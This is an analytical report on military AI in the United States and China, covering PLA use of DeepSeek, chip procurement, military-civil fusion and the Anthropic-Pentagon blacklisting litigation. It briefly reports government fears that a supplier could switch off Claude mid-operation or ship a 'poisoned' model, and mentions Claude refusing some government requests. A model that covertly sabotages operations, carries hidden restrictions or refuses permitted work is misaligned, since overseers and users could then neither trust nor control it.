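The PLA also benefits from AI that it did not pay to develop. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, releases open-weight models, meaning anyone can download the numerical values that make them work. A military contractor can adapt such a model and run it on a closed network without DeepSeek's help.

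According to *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, from the American research group the Jamestown Foundation, PLA researchers have discussed many uses for DeepSeek's models, and some trials have begun. Private companies won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek-based tools for the PLA, and the foundation suggests they may respond to new technology faster than state-owned enterprises. Open weights also help small companies compete, since they can sell a military tool without paying to train a large model.

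The US State Department told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence services. The Chinese military's use of DeepSeek's models does not prove this, because the company cannot stop people from using models they have already downloaded. Proving it would require evidence of something more, such as technical help or shared data.

Chips are harder to obtain than open-weight models, and the PLA has kept seeking American chips. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports that PLA units and academies requested particular chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025. Nearly half the requests were for Nvidia's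 A100 and A800. The United States did not restrict these chips until 2022 and 2023, so not every request was an attempt to evade the controls.

Nvidia replied that advanced AI systems usually need at least 100,000 chips, far more than the records mention, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*. This is good reason to doubt that the PLA used these chips to train its own frontier model. But adapting and running an existing open-weight model takes far fewer chips, so even small purchases could be useful.

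Chinese civilian companies' access to American chips may matter more to the PLA than its own purchases. Probasco and colleagues found evidence that the PLA uses Chinese language models trained on American chips. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), two of those researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, used the PLA's procurement documents to argue for tighter limits on China's access to these chips.

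### Does fusion work?

Observers disagree about how far China has joined its civilian and military sectors. AFPC describes an "extensive system of military-civil fusion" that China can use to become the world leader in AI. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) that American officials had overstated the strategy's success. In their view, China was partly trying to copy links between industry and the military that the United States already had.

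Procurement records since then show that civilian suppliers sell the PLA products with clear military uses. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors in McFaul and colleagues' study were founded after 2010. The nontraditional vendors won 61 per cent of the contracts for which the records show them bidding, almost the same rate as state-owned enterprises. However, each notice names only the three most competitive bidders, so the true success rates are probably lower and could differ more between the two groups.

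The case that fusion caused this change is weaker. China's technology industry grew rapidly during the same years, so the PLA might have bought more from private companies without it. McFaul and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the policy was responsible. They also note that private companies still face high barriers, especially when selling major weapons, and that 11 of the 15 suppliers with the most contracts were state-owned enterprises or research institutions tied to the defence sector.

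The records suggest that military-civil fusion is happening in practice in software, data analysis and small drones, where private companies regularly win contracts. State-owned enterprises still dominate major weapons. The records cannot show whether civilian suppliers have made the PLA more effective, because the PLA does not publish evidence of how their products perform in use.

### The American and Chinese agendas compared

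The two governments' civilian goals have become more alike. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* compares Trump's AI Action Plan with China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, both released in July 2025, China's at a conference in Shanghai. Both plans promote wider domestic use of AI, exports and open models, and put economic growth ahead of safety. The American plan is more specific about testing for dangerous capabilities, while China's puts more emphasis on cooperation through international organisations.

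| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Overall goal | "Global AI dominance" | Become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 and use AI throughout the economy |
| Who leads | The president sets goals, Congress controls funding, and private companies build frontier models | Party leaders and the State Council set goals, local governments carry them out, and companies build most leading models |
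| How money flows | Mostly private investment, with federal contracts, research money and loans | Company investment, with guidance funds, state banks, tax relief and local budgets |
| Military spending on AI | Many budget requests are public, but some programmes are classified | No public total; published contracts are mostly small |
| Open-weight models | The government encourages them but leaves the choice to developers; the Pentagon's main AI suppliers mostly sell closed models | The State Council wants universities to reward open-source work; PLA contractors build on DeepSeek's models |

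Just Security expects results to depend on how well each government carries out its plans. Beijing can mobilise provinces and large companies quickly, but they may follow its instructions unevenly. Washington has to coordinate federal agencies, states and private companies that can resist its policies. According to The Decoder, CSET researchers think that the United States still leads in computing power and operational experience, but that slow procurement and disputes with companies such as Anthropic are weakening its position.

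## What happens when an AI company refuses the military's terms?

An American AI company that refuses the Pentagon's terms can lose more than the contract. In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rejected a clause that would have let the military use them for any lawful purpose. Within a week, President Trump had told every federal agency to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Hegseth had declared the company a risk to national security. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other. No Chinese AI company is known to have publicly refused the PLA, and one that did would have weaker legal protection than an American company.

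### From contract to blacklist

The fullest public account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the facts that neither side contested. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version built for national security work. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed a two-year agreement with the company in July 2025.

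Anthropic gave the Pentagon more freedom than it gave its ordinary customers. Its policy for the military allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But it always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and the mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

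The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then exchanged draft terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, for three months. During those talks, Hegseth made the demand a rule for all Pentagon AI contracts in his January strategy.

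Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account by Anthropic's head of policy, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to meet defence needs, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because one treats Anthropic as a danger and the other treats it as essential.

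Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. The Treasury, the State Department and other departments began cutting off Claude within days. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company estimated that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

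Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, after the announcements, and the Pentagon's chief information officer then gave staff 180 days to remove Claude from military systems. Michael was still negotiating on 4 March, when he emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws. Each lets the Pentagon exclude a technology supplier, but they define a supply chain risk differently, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

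| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What might they do? | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Which court ruled? | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
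| What did it decide? | Set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026 |

Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March. In August she ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech, denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand, and exceeded its powers under section 3252. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote three days after the public announcements, in which he complained that Anthropic had acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael supplied it himself while leading the negotiations.

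The government's account of the danger also changed. In mid-March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from new versions, and government lawyers later argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" model. Meanwhile, officials were discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in cybersecurity. Lin found this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

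In April the appeals court refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military procurement during a war.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had examined one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and gave it little weight because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

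Katsas held that section 4713 requires no bad motive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report on the ruling, he wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that because "manipulate" appears in a list that includes sabotage, it must mean something subversive or deceptive, not openly enforcing a contract. She warned that if Anthropic's replacement rejected the Pentagon's terms, Hegseth could label it a security threat too.

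The rulings differ more on the government's motive than on the statutes. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But he concluded that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, while Lin concluded that the Pentagon was retaliating for public criticism. One government filing supports Lin's conclusion. In it, the Pentagon said it feared secret changes to the model whatever rights the contract gave it, so the alleged risk might have remained even if Anthropic had accepted the term. Katsas's explanation is still possible if officials first came to distrust Anthropic because of the refusal.

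On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when the congressional record points to a narrower set of threats. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

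For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but Lin's ruling prevents it from enforcing the wider ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. She also found that eight civilian agencies had acted unlawfully when they cut off Claude on Trump's orders, though any agency may still end a contract lawfully.

### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon's main argument is that if a supplier can forbid a lawful operation, its executives are making military policy without answering to voters. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, while Congress and the courts set the legal limits. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operations, and said "unelected tech executives" would not decide the fate of the armed forces. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, puts the point more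 mildly. Thayer, who filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the appeals court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a tool the military depends on.

The Pentagon also argues that soldiers must be able to rely on their tools. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and gave two reasons for his distrust. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its bans. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny, media reports in the court record identify the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás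 Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Even so, a commander has good reason to avoid software that might require calling its maker during a battle.

New versions create a more lasting problem because an AI company cannot patch a model like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which may refuse tasks that the old model performed. Keeping the old version would avoid this, but Katsas objected that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI "trapped in amber".

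The Pentagon's argument is weakest on whether Anthropic can control its models remotely. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model running on Pentagon systems. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before use, and officials did not explain why those tests would miss a hidden restriction. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Judge Neomi Rao used the same phrase at the May hearing, which Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* covered. If the danger is that a model's workings can't be inspected, it also applies to models from suppliers that accepted the clause.

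The Pentagon has also not explained who decides what is "lawful" when the law is unclear. In practice, government lawyers usually decide first, often in secret, and the Pentagon can rewrite or waive many of its own rules. A contract clause allowing any lawful use therefore gives officials some influence over the limits meant to bind them.

The Pentagon also did not need a blacklist just to stop buying Claude, since it could have ended its own contract. Katsas answered that many contractors had built Claude into their products, and that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over the delay and expense of examining each contractor's use.

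### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons is mainly technical. Language models make mistakes that are hard to predict, and the danger grows when they act with little supervision. According to Katsas, the ban covers a Claude that "independently identifies and classifies an object as a military target", decides that the conditions for an attack are met, and launches a weapon. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company's limits came from its knowledge of the models' "edge cases, and failure modes", not from doubts about military judgement. But in his public statement of 26 February he said that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them reliable.

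Anthropic argues that surveillance law has fallen behind the technology. American agencies can buy commercial records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. The harm used to be limited because analysts could never read millions of such records, but a model can combine them into a profile of each person. Every purchase might be lawful even though the result resembles a search that would normally need a judge's approval. A clause permitting any lawful use would allow this. Amodei also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

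Anthropic added that a company should be free to decline work. It accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier.

Anthropic has not published a test that a model would have to pass before the company lifted its ban on autonomous weapons, or said who would run it. Models improve quickly, so a judgement about their reliability in January 2026 may soon be out of date. It is also unclear whether the ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" covers weapons that Directive 3000.09 counts as semi-autonomous.

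Democratic legitimacy is a harder problem for the company. If surveillance law has a gap, Congress is the proper body to close it, and one supplier's contract cannot stop the Pentagon from using a rival's model. Anthropic also could not check whether the Pentagon respected its bans, so the bans depended on the Pentagon's honesty. Walking away is also less simple once a product is part of classified systems. The Pentagon gave itself six months to replace Claude, and a refusal during a war could leave it with a worse tool for much of that time.

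### The termination clause in Memorandum 11

Three months after the blacklisting, Trump gave agencies a more general way to deal with uncooperative suppliers. Memorandum 11 directs the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. Crowell & Moring explain that agencies may terminate for convenience or for default. Termination for convenience assigns no blame, and the government normally pays for work already done. An agency that terminates for default treats the company as having broken the contract, which can make the company liable for extra costs and damage its chances of winning later work.

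The word "repeatedly" suggests that a single refusal would not trigger the clause. But "conduct" could cover public criticism as well as a supplier's behaviour under a contract. The clause applies only as far as the law permits, and under Lin's reasoning an agency could not use it to punish speech. Under the appeals court's reasoning, an agency could still say that it was reacting to a rejected term. The clause also allows a waiver, which could be used to keep a supplier that the military cannot easily replace.

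The effect on other companies may be larger than the number of terminations suggests. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the September ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a supply chain risk. CCIA supported Anthropic in court, but its concern is reasonable because a company that cannot tell which objections are safe may stop raising them.

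Congress may find it harder to learn about such disputes. On 20 November 2026 Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House immediately about congressional requests concerning their dealings with the executive branch. According to Crowell & Moring, contractors must withhold any communications that officials consider privileged.

### What other suppliers agreed to

Anthropic's main competitors had relaxed their military policies before Hegseth wrote his clause. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024 but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. In December 2024 it agreed to work with Anduril on defending against drones. In 2018, after the Project Maven protests, Google adopted principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed both promises in February 2025.

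In November 2024, Meta exempted American national security agencies and their contractors from the ban on military use in its licence for Llama, a family of open-weight models. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the PLA had adapted a Llama model for military purposes. The ban had restrained companies that Meta could sue in an American court, but not the PLA.

Within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, OpenAI announced an agreement to deploy its models on classified Pentagon networks. According to the excerpts OpenAI published, the Pentagon may use the models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially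 purchased data. In an internal Anthropic memo that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater".

This criticism is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. The added wording on purchased data addresses one of Anthropic's main worries, although the word "intentionally" could still allow accidental collection. The weapons clause mostly repeats existing rules, so an autonomous weapon that passed senior review might comply with the contract. OpenAI says the agreement refers to the rules in force at signing, so relaxing the directive later would not change the contract. Outsiders cannot confirm this without the full text.

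OpenAI also says that it runs the models only in the cloud, keeps its own safety filters, and involves staff with security clearances. A cloud-only model cannot run on board a drone that has lost its connection. If OpenAI's description is accurate, it has more technical control over its deployed models than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. That would fit poorly with the Pentagon's claim that it cannot tolerate a supplier able to switch off its models.

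Elon Musk's xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work in February. In April The Information reported that Google had agreed to "any lawful" government use of its AI. Google's contract reportedly says the AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. In May the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with companies including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

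These deals show that, under the clause, suppliers can still record their concerns and may keep some technical safeguards, but the Pentagon resists any contractual limit that would let a company overrule it. Some people inside these companies disagree, and employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court.

### Chinese companies' duty to assist the state

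Several Chinese laws require companies to help the state. Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work. The 2015 National Security Law requires them to give necessary support to security agencies and relevant military bodies. Under the 2010 National Defence Mobilisation Law, the government can requisition civilian property and services once it has ordered a mobilisation.

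Lawyers disagree about how far these duties go. In 2018 a Chinese law firm working for the telecommunications company Huawei argued that the laws did not let the state force Huawei to plant back doors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied that the wording matters less than whether a company could resist in practice. His point is especially strong in military matters. China's Administrative Litigation Law bars courts from hearing suits over acts of state such as national defence, so a Chinese company could not expect a ruling like Lin's.

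None of these laws clearly obliges a company to bid for an ordinary PLA contract in peacetime. The PLA usually advertises for suppliers, and companies can choose not to respond. The US government also has powers to compel companies, and Hegseth threatened to use one of them, the Defense Production Act. The two countries differ more in what a company can do after it refuses. Anthropic could publish its reasons, keep selling to other customers and challenge the government before independent judges.

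The closest Chinese examples are promises about products, not refusals addressed to the PLA. In 2022, the robot maker Unitree and five other robotics companies pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots. In May 2024, Chinese state television showed PLA troops exercising in Cambodia with a rifle-carrying robot dog that resembled a Unitree model. Unitree said it did not sell to the military. That could be true even if the robot was a Unitree, because the PLA can buy commercial robots through dealers and add the weapons itself.

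American sanctions give Chinese companies a reason to avoid working with China's military. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put the AI developer Zhipu on its Entity List for allegedly helping to modernise that military, so suppliers need a licence to sell it American technology. The same month, the Pentagon added Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, to its list of Chinese military companies. Both companies objected. Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, challenged its place on the Pentagon's list in court. In 2026 the D.C. Circuit found procedural errors but did not cancel the listing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted this outcome when it compared Hesai's case with Anthropic's.

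The threat of sanctions should matter most to companies that need American chips, foreign customers or foreign investors. But it may lead them to hide military work behind subsidiaries and resellers rather than refuse it, and a company already on a list has less to lose by taking PLA contracts openly. Nobody outside China can measure how many companies the threat deters, because procurement notices don't show which companies decided not to bid.

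## Do military money and looser rules change what AI researchers work on?

State contracts have changed what some technology companies develop, according to studies of small American firms and Chinese facial-recognition companies. These studies don't cover developers of frontier models, which have far more money of their own. The evidence on looser rules is weaker because none of the studies separates the effect of deregulation from that of spending.

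### What would have happened anyway

To measure the effect of state money or looser rules, economists would need to know what researchers and companies would have built without the money, or with the old rules still in force. Nobody can observe that directly, so they compare firms that got the money with similar firms that didn't.

Military spending on AI and the amount of AI research have both risen, but this does not show that military money changes what researchers work on. The Pentagon began buying chatbots after companies had shown that they were useful, so in that case the research led to the spending. Rivalry with China could also have raised both military budgets and private investment. And a state grant may fund work that a company would have paid for itself, in which case the research stays the same.

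In a study described in Inkstick's *Deep Dive*, three researchers at Brazilian universities scored the United States and China "yes" or "no" on five factors, including government investment, military integration and a dynamic private sector. They concluded that government investment and military integration were the "most decisive factors" for leading in AI. But the study covers only these two countries, both leaders in AI, so almost any trait they share could look decisive. It includes no country that spent heavily on military AI and fell behind, and none that did well without such spending.

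### Defence budgets and private research

Government research money might add to what companies spend on research or replace it. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, tested which happens, using data on industries in OECD countries, most of them wealthy democracies, and on firms in France.

Governments tend to fund industries that already look promising, so a simple comparison of public funding and private research would mislead. Moretti and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, something that changes the funding but should not affect private research in any other way. They used changes in the country's military research budget to predict how much defence research money each industry would get. If a government spends more on military research after a terrorist attack, for example, aircraft makers get a larger share of the increase than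 food companies. The attack had nothing to do with how promising aircraft research was that year, so any extra private research that follows is probably due to the money.

One study found that a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research led companies to increase their own research spending by 5 to 6 per cent. On average, then, defence funding increases private research spending.

The same ratio can't hold for frontier AI. If a government funds $1 billion of research in a field where companies spend $200 billion, another $100 million of public money would be a 10 per cent increase. The estimate would then imply $10 billion to $12 billion of extra private research, which is not believable. The result makes more sense in industries where the state pays for a larger share of the research.

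Moretti and colleagues also measured how much research companies did, not what it was about, so their results don't show whether a company that hires more engineers because of a defence contract moves engineers from medical images to radar.

### Open and narrow Air Force competitions

The US Air Force funds research at small firms through the Small Business Innovation Research programme. Its officials traditionally set very specific topics for these awards, such as finding a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018 the Air Force also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

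*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compares the two kinds of award. Three evaluators score each proposal, and firms ranked above a cutoff win. Firms that barely won should be much like firms that barely lost, so the award is the likely reason for any later difference between them. This method is called a regression discontinuity design. The main sample contains 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had not previously won one of these awards. The study follows them until early 2023.

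| Later outcome | Effect of an open award | Effect of a narrow award |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the programme | 11.4 percentage points more likely | No significant effect |
| Venture capital investment | About 12 points more likely | No effect |
| At least one patent | 8.9 points more likely | Slightly less likely, on weak evidence |
| A patent of above-average originality | 7 points more likely | No effect |
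| Another award from the same programme | No effect | More likely, on weak evidence |

Howell and colleagues warn that the size of the first effect is uncertain, but the general pattern held up in several checks. To test whether the pattern arose because open competitions attracted younger, more ambitious firms, the researchers looked at 507 firms that had applied to narrow competitions before they applied to an open one. Winning an open award still made these firms more likely to get military contracts and original patents.

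The awards are small, but winning one suggests that much larger contracts may follow. A start-up can use an award to show investors that the Air Force is interested in its product, which makes it easier to raise money. Anduril won its first government contract, an open award, in 2019 and had received at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023. It had venture capital before the award, so it might have succeeded anyway.

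These results cast some doubt on whether the military can steer research by choosing topics. Officials had the most control over subjects in the narrow competitions, but winning one did not lead firms to patent more or sell more to the military. Firms in the open competitions chose their own subjects, and many adapted products they were already developing for civilian customers. The Air Force got more new technology by giving up some control, which fits the trade-off between competence and control that Johansen and Kruck describe.

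The study's findings apply well to small makers of drones and military software but poorly to OpenAI or Google, because the typical applicant had about five employees and a small award could change its prospects. The programme also has no classified projects, so the study can't show how secret work affects a company's research.

### Police data and Chinese software

Governments can also influence research through the data they share. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) studies this in China's facial-recognition industry. A company that works for a Chinese police department may be able to train its algorithms on the department's street-camera video, which no private company could collect on the same scale.

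The researchers identified 7,837 facial-recognition firms and matched them with government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and with official records of new software. They compared each firm's output before and after its first contract with a police or other public security agency. They then compared firms whose contracts came from areas with many surveillance cameras per person to those whose contracts came from areas with few.

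This method, called triple differences, is meant to separate the effect of data from the other benefits of a government contract. Firms in both groups gained income, a reputation and official contacts, so if those with access to more cameras then produced more software, the extra data is the most likely cause.

Over three years, a data-rich contract led to about 1.9 more commercial products than a data-poor one, an increase of 20.2 per cent over the level before the contract. It also led to 2.9 more products for government customers, an increase of 51.9 per cent. These estimates are fairly uncertain, with ranges of roughly 0.8 to 2.9 for commercial products and 1.7 to 4.2 for government products. Companies with the two types of contract had been developing software at similar rates beforehand, which supports the view that the data-rich contracts caused the increases.

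The study has some weaknesses. Data-rich contracts tended to go to older firms with more capital, though accounting for this barely changed the result. The machine-learning model used to sort products by type of customer had a median accuracy of only 72 per cent. Product counts also do not measure quality or sales.

Even so, this is the most direct evidence that state contracts can change what AI companies make. The firms produced more software for both government and civilian use, but government software grew faster and became a larger share of their output.

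*AI-tocracy*, a related study by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, found that local unrest led Chinese authorities to buy more facial-recognition AI, and that this demand stimulated innovation in other uses too. Better algorithms don't cause protests, so it is hard to explain the finding by saying that the authorities were only responding to better technology.

Both studies concern policing, and their findings may not apply to military data. Video of faces can help a company build a product for shops, but submarine sonar recordings have few civilian uses, and secrecy rules may stop a company from reusing them. Language models also learn mainly from text and code that companies gather themselves, so government data probably matters more for specialised systems.

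### Surveillance in computer-vision research

Economic studies count contracts, patents and products. Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues instead examined the content of research in computer vision, the field that teaches machines to interpret images. They analysed more than 19,000 papers and more than 23,000 patents in a study published in *Nature* in 2025. In samples of 100 each, 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents involved extracting data about people, according to Nature Asia (2025). Some papers referred to people as "objects", which made the possible use for surveillance less obvious.

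An earlier version, Kalluri (2023), linked computer-vision papers to more than 11,000 surveillance patents. At 74 per cent of the institutions whose papers had led to patents of any kind, most of those papers had been used in surveillance patents. The same was true of 83 per cent of countries.

In an earlier study, CSET found a much lower share, with less than 10 per cent of computer-vision papers published in English between 2015 and 2019 relevant to visual surveillance. Regional shares were about 5 to 8 per cent. The two results are compatible because the definitions differ. CSET counted work on tasks, such as facial recognition, that could help someone monitor individuals or groups. Kalluri and colleagues counted any extraction of data about people, which would include software that helps a car avoid pedestrians.

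The two figures show that surveillance companies can use much of what the field produces, whatever the researchers intended, but not that armies or police forces set its direction. Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!* points out that computer vision is also useful for robotics, protein design and climate models, so a focus on people was not inevitable. But researchers may have focused on people because photographs of them are plentiful, or because social media companies and car makers wanted the results. Testing for military influence would require matching each paper with its funding and comparing military-funded papers with similar ones that had no military money.

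### The military's share of AI spending

The Pentagon publishes no total for its spending on AI, so its share of the market depends on what one counts. The table compares four amounts from American budgets and contracts with the capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, which together reported roughly $400 billion for 2025. Capital spending pays for lasting assets such as data centres and chips.

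| Military spending | Amount per year | Compared with $400 billion |
|---|---|---|
| AI and digital testing in the July 2025 law, spread over about four years | About $0.25 billion | 0.06% |
| Contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, if the Pentagon paid the maximum | $0.4 billion | 0.1% |
| Request for autonomous systems, fiscal 2026 | $13.4 billion | 3.4% |
| Request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, fiscal 2027 | $54.6 billion | 13.7% |

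The second row spreads the four agreements' combined maximum of $800 million over two years, although the Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's models.

The two larger figures are even less comparable with spending on AI models, because they also include spending on hardware. The $400 billion is imprecise too, because it includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. The companies planned to spend much more in 2026, which would lower all four percentages.

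For general-purpose models, the military's share is probably well below 1 per cent. Companies would almost certainly have trained large language models without the Pentagon, because they expect to earn far more from businesses and consumers. The military's importance varies widely between companies, though. A company that makes attack drones may have no other important customer, and the military can then decide almost everything about its products.

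### How a small customer can still steer

A customer with a small share of the market can still influence a company if it asks for something specific, has something the company can't get elsewhere, or may buy much more later.

Contract terms are the clearest example. The Intercept, an American news site, obtained more than 400 pages of the Pentagon's AI contracts by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the four companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes that included combat, intelligence and logistics. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told the outlet that the documents show engineers working closely with the Pentagon on surveillance and targeting systems. The Pentagon blacked out much of the text, so it is hard to tell how many engineers were involved or what they would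 otherwise have worked on.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a document in which the Pentagon asked for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was an early draft, that the company rejected the wording, and that the final contract leaves it out. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was labelled a draft.

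The contract's final wording is uncertain because of the dispute, but both sides' accounts support the claim that the Pentagon asked for such a model. The request would have been an attempt to influence technical work, since developers have to train or adjust a model to change how often it refuses. But it would have been a modest attempt, because a military model that refuses to discuss explosives is of little use, and developers can reduce such refusals late in development without changing the research behind the original model.

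The military can also influence research by releasing data. *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (2025) describes a programme in which the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have published challenge problems with datasets that anyone can use. A free dataset can attract academics to a problem they might otherwise ignore, at little cost to the military. But popular challenges may just attract people who already work on similar problems, and a count of participants would not show how many had changed topics.

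The prospect of later sales may matter more than the first contract. Howell and colleagues think this partly explains why the open awards worked. The same could be true for frontier companies that expect the military to become a major customer, although each would have to weigh those sales against its civilian business.

The government can also threaten to cut funding unrelated to AI. In October 2026, *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had told 30 universities to review their links with foreign institutions or risk losing federal funding. Some then ended research partnerships. A university may depend on federal money for much of its science, so such a threat has far more influence than an AI grant. The order affected whom researchers could work with, and it could indirectly change what they studied if a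 foreign partner had supplied a project's data, equipment or expertise.

These examples make it plausible that a small military share has a large effect on specialised products and on the final adjustment of general models. They are much weaker evidence that the military determines how companies design and train those models in the first place.

### Why the effect of looser rules is hard to measure

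The studies by Moretti, Howell and Beraja measure the effects of money, contracts or data, but none tests what happens when a military relaxes a rule.

The American changes of 2026 would be hard to study even with good data. The January strategy applied to the whole Pentagon at once, so no comparable programmes kept the old rules. It also came six months after Congress approved a large increase in military spending, so if companies develop more autonomous weapons in 2027, the cause could be the money, the new rules or both. Research that began after the strategy may also take years to appear in papers, patents or products.

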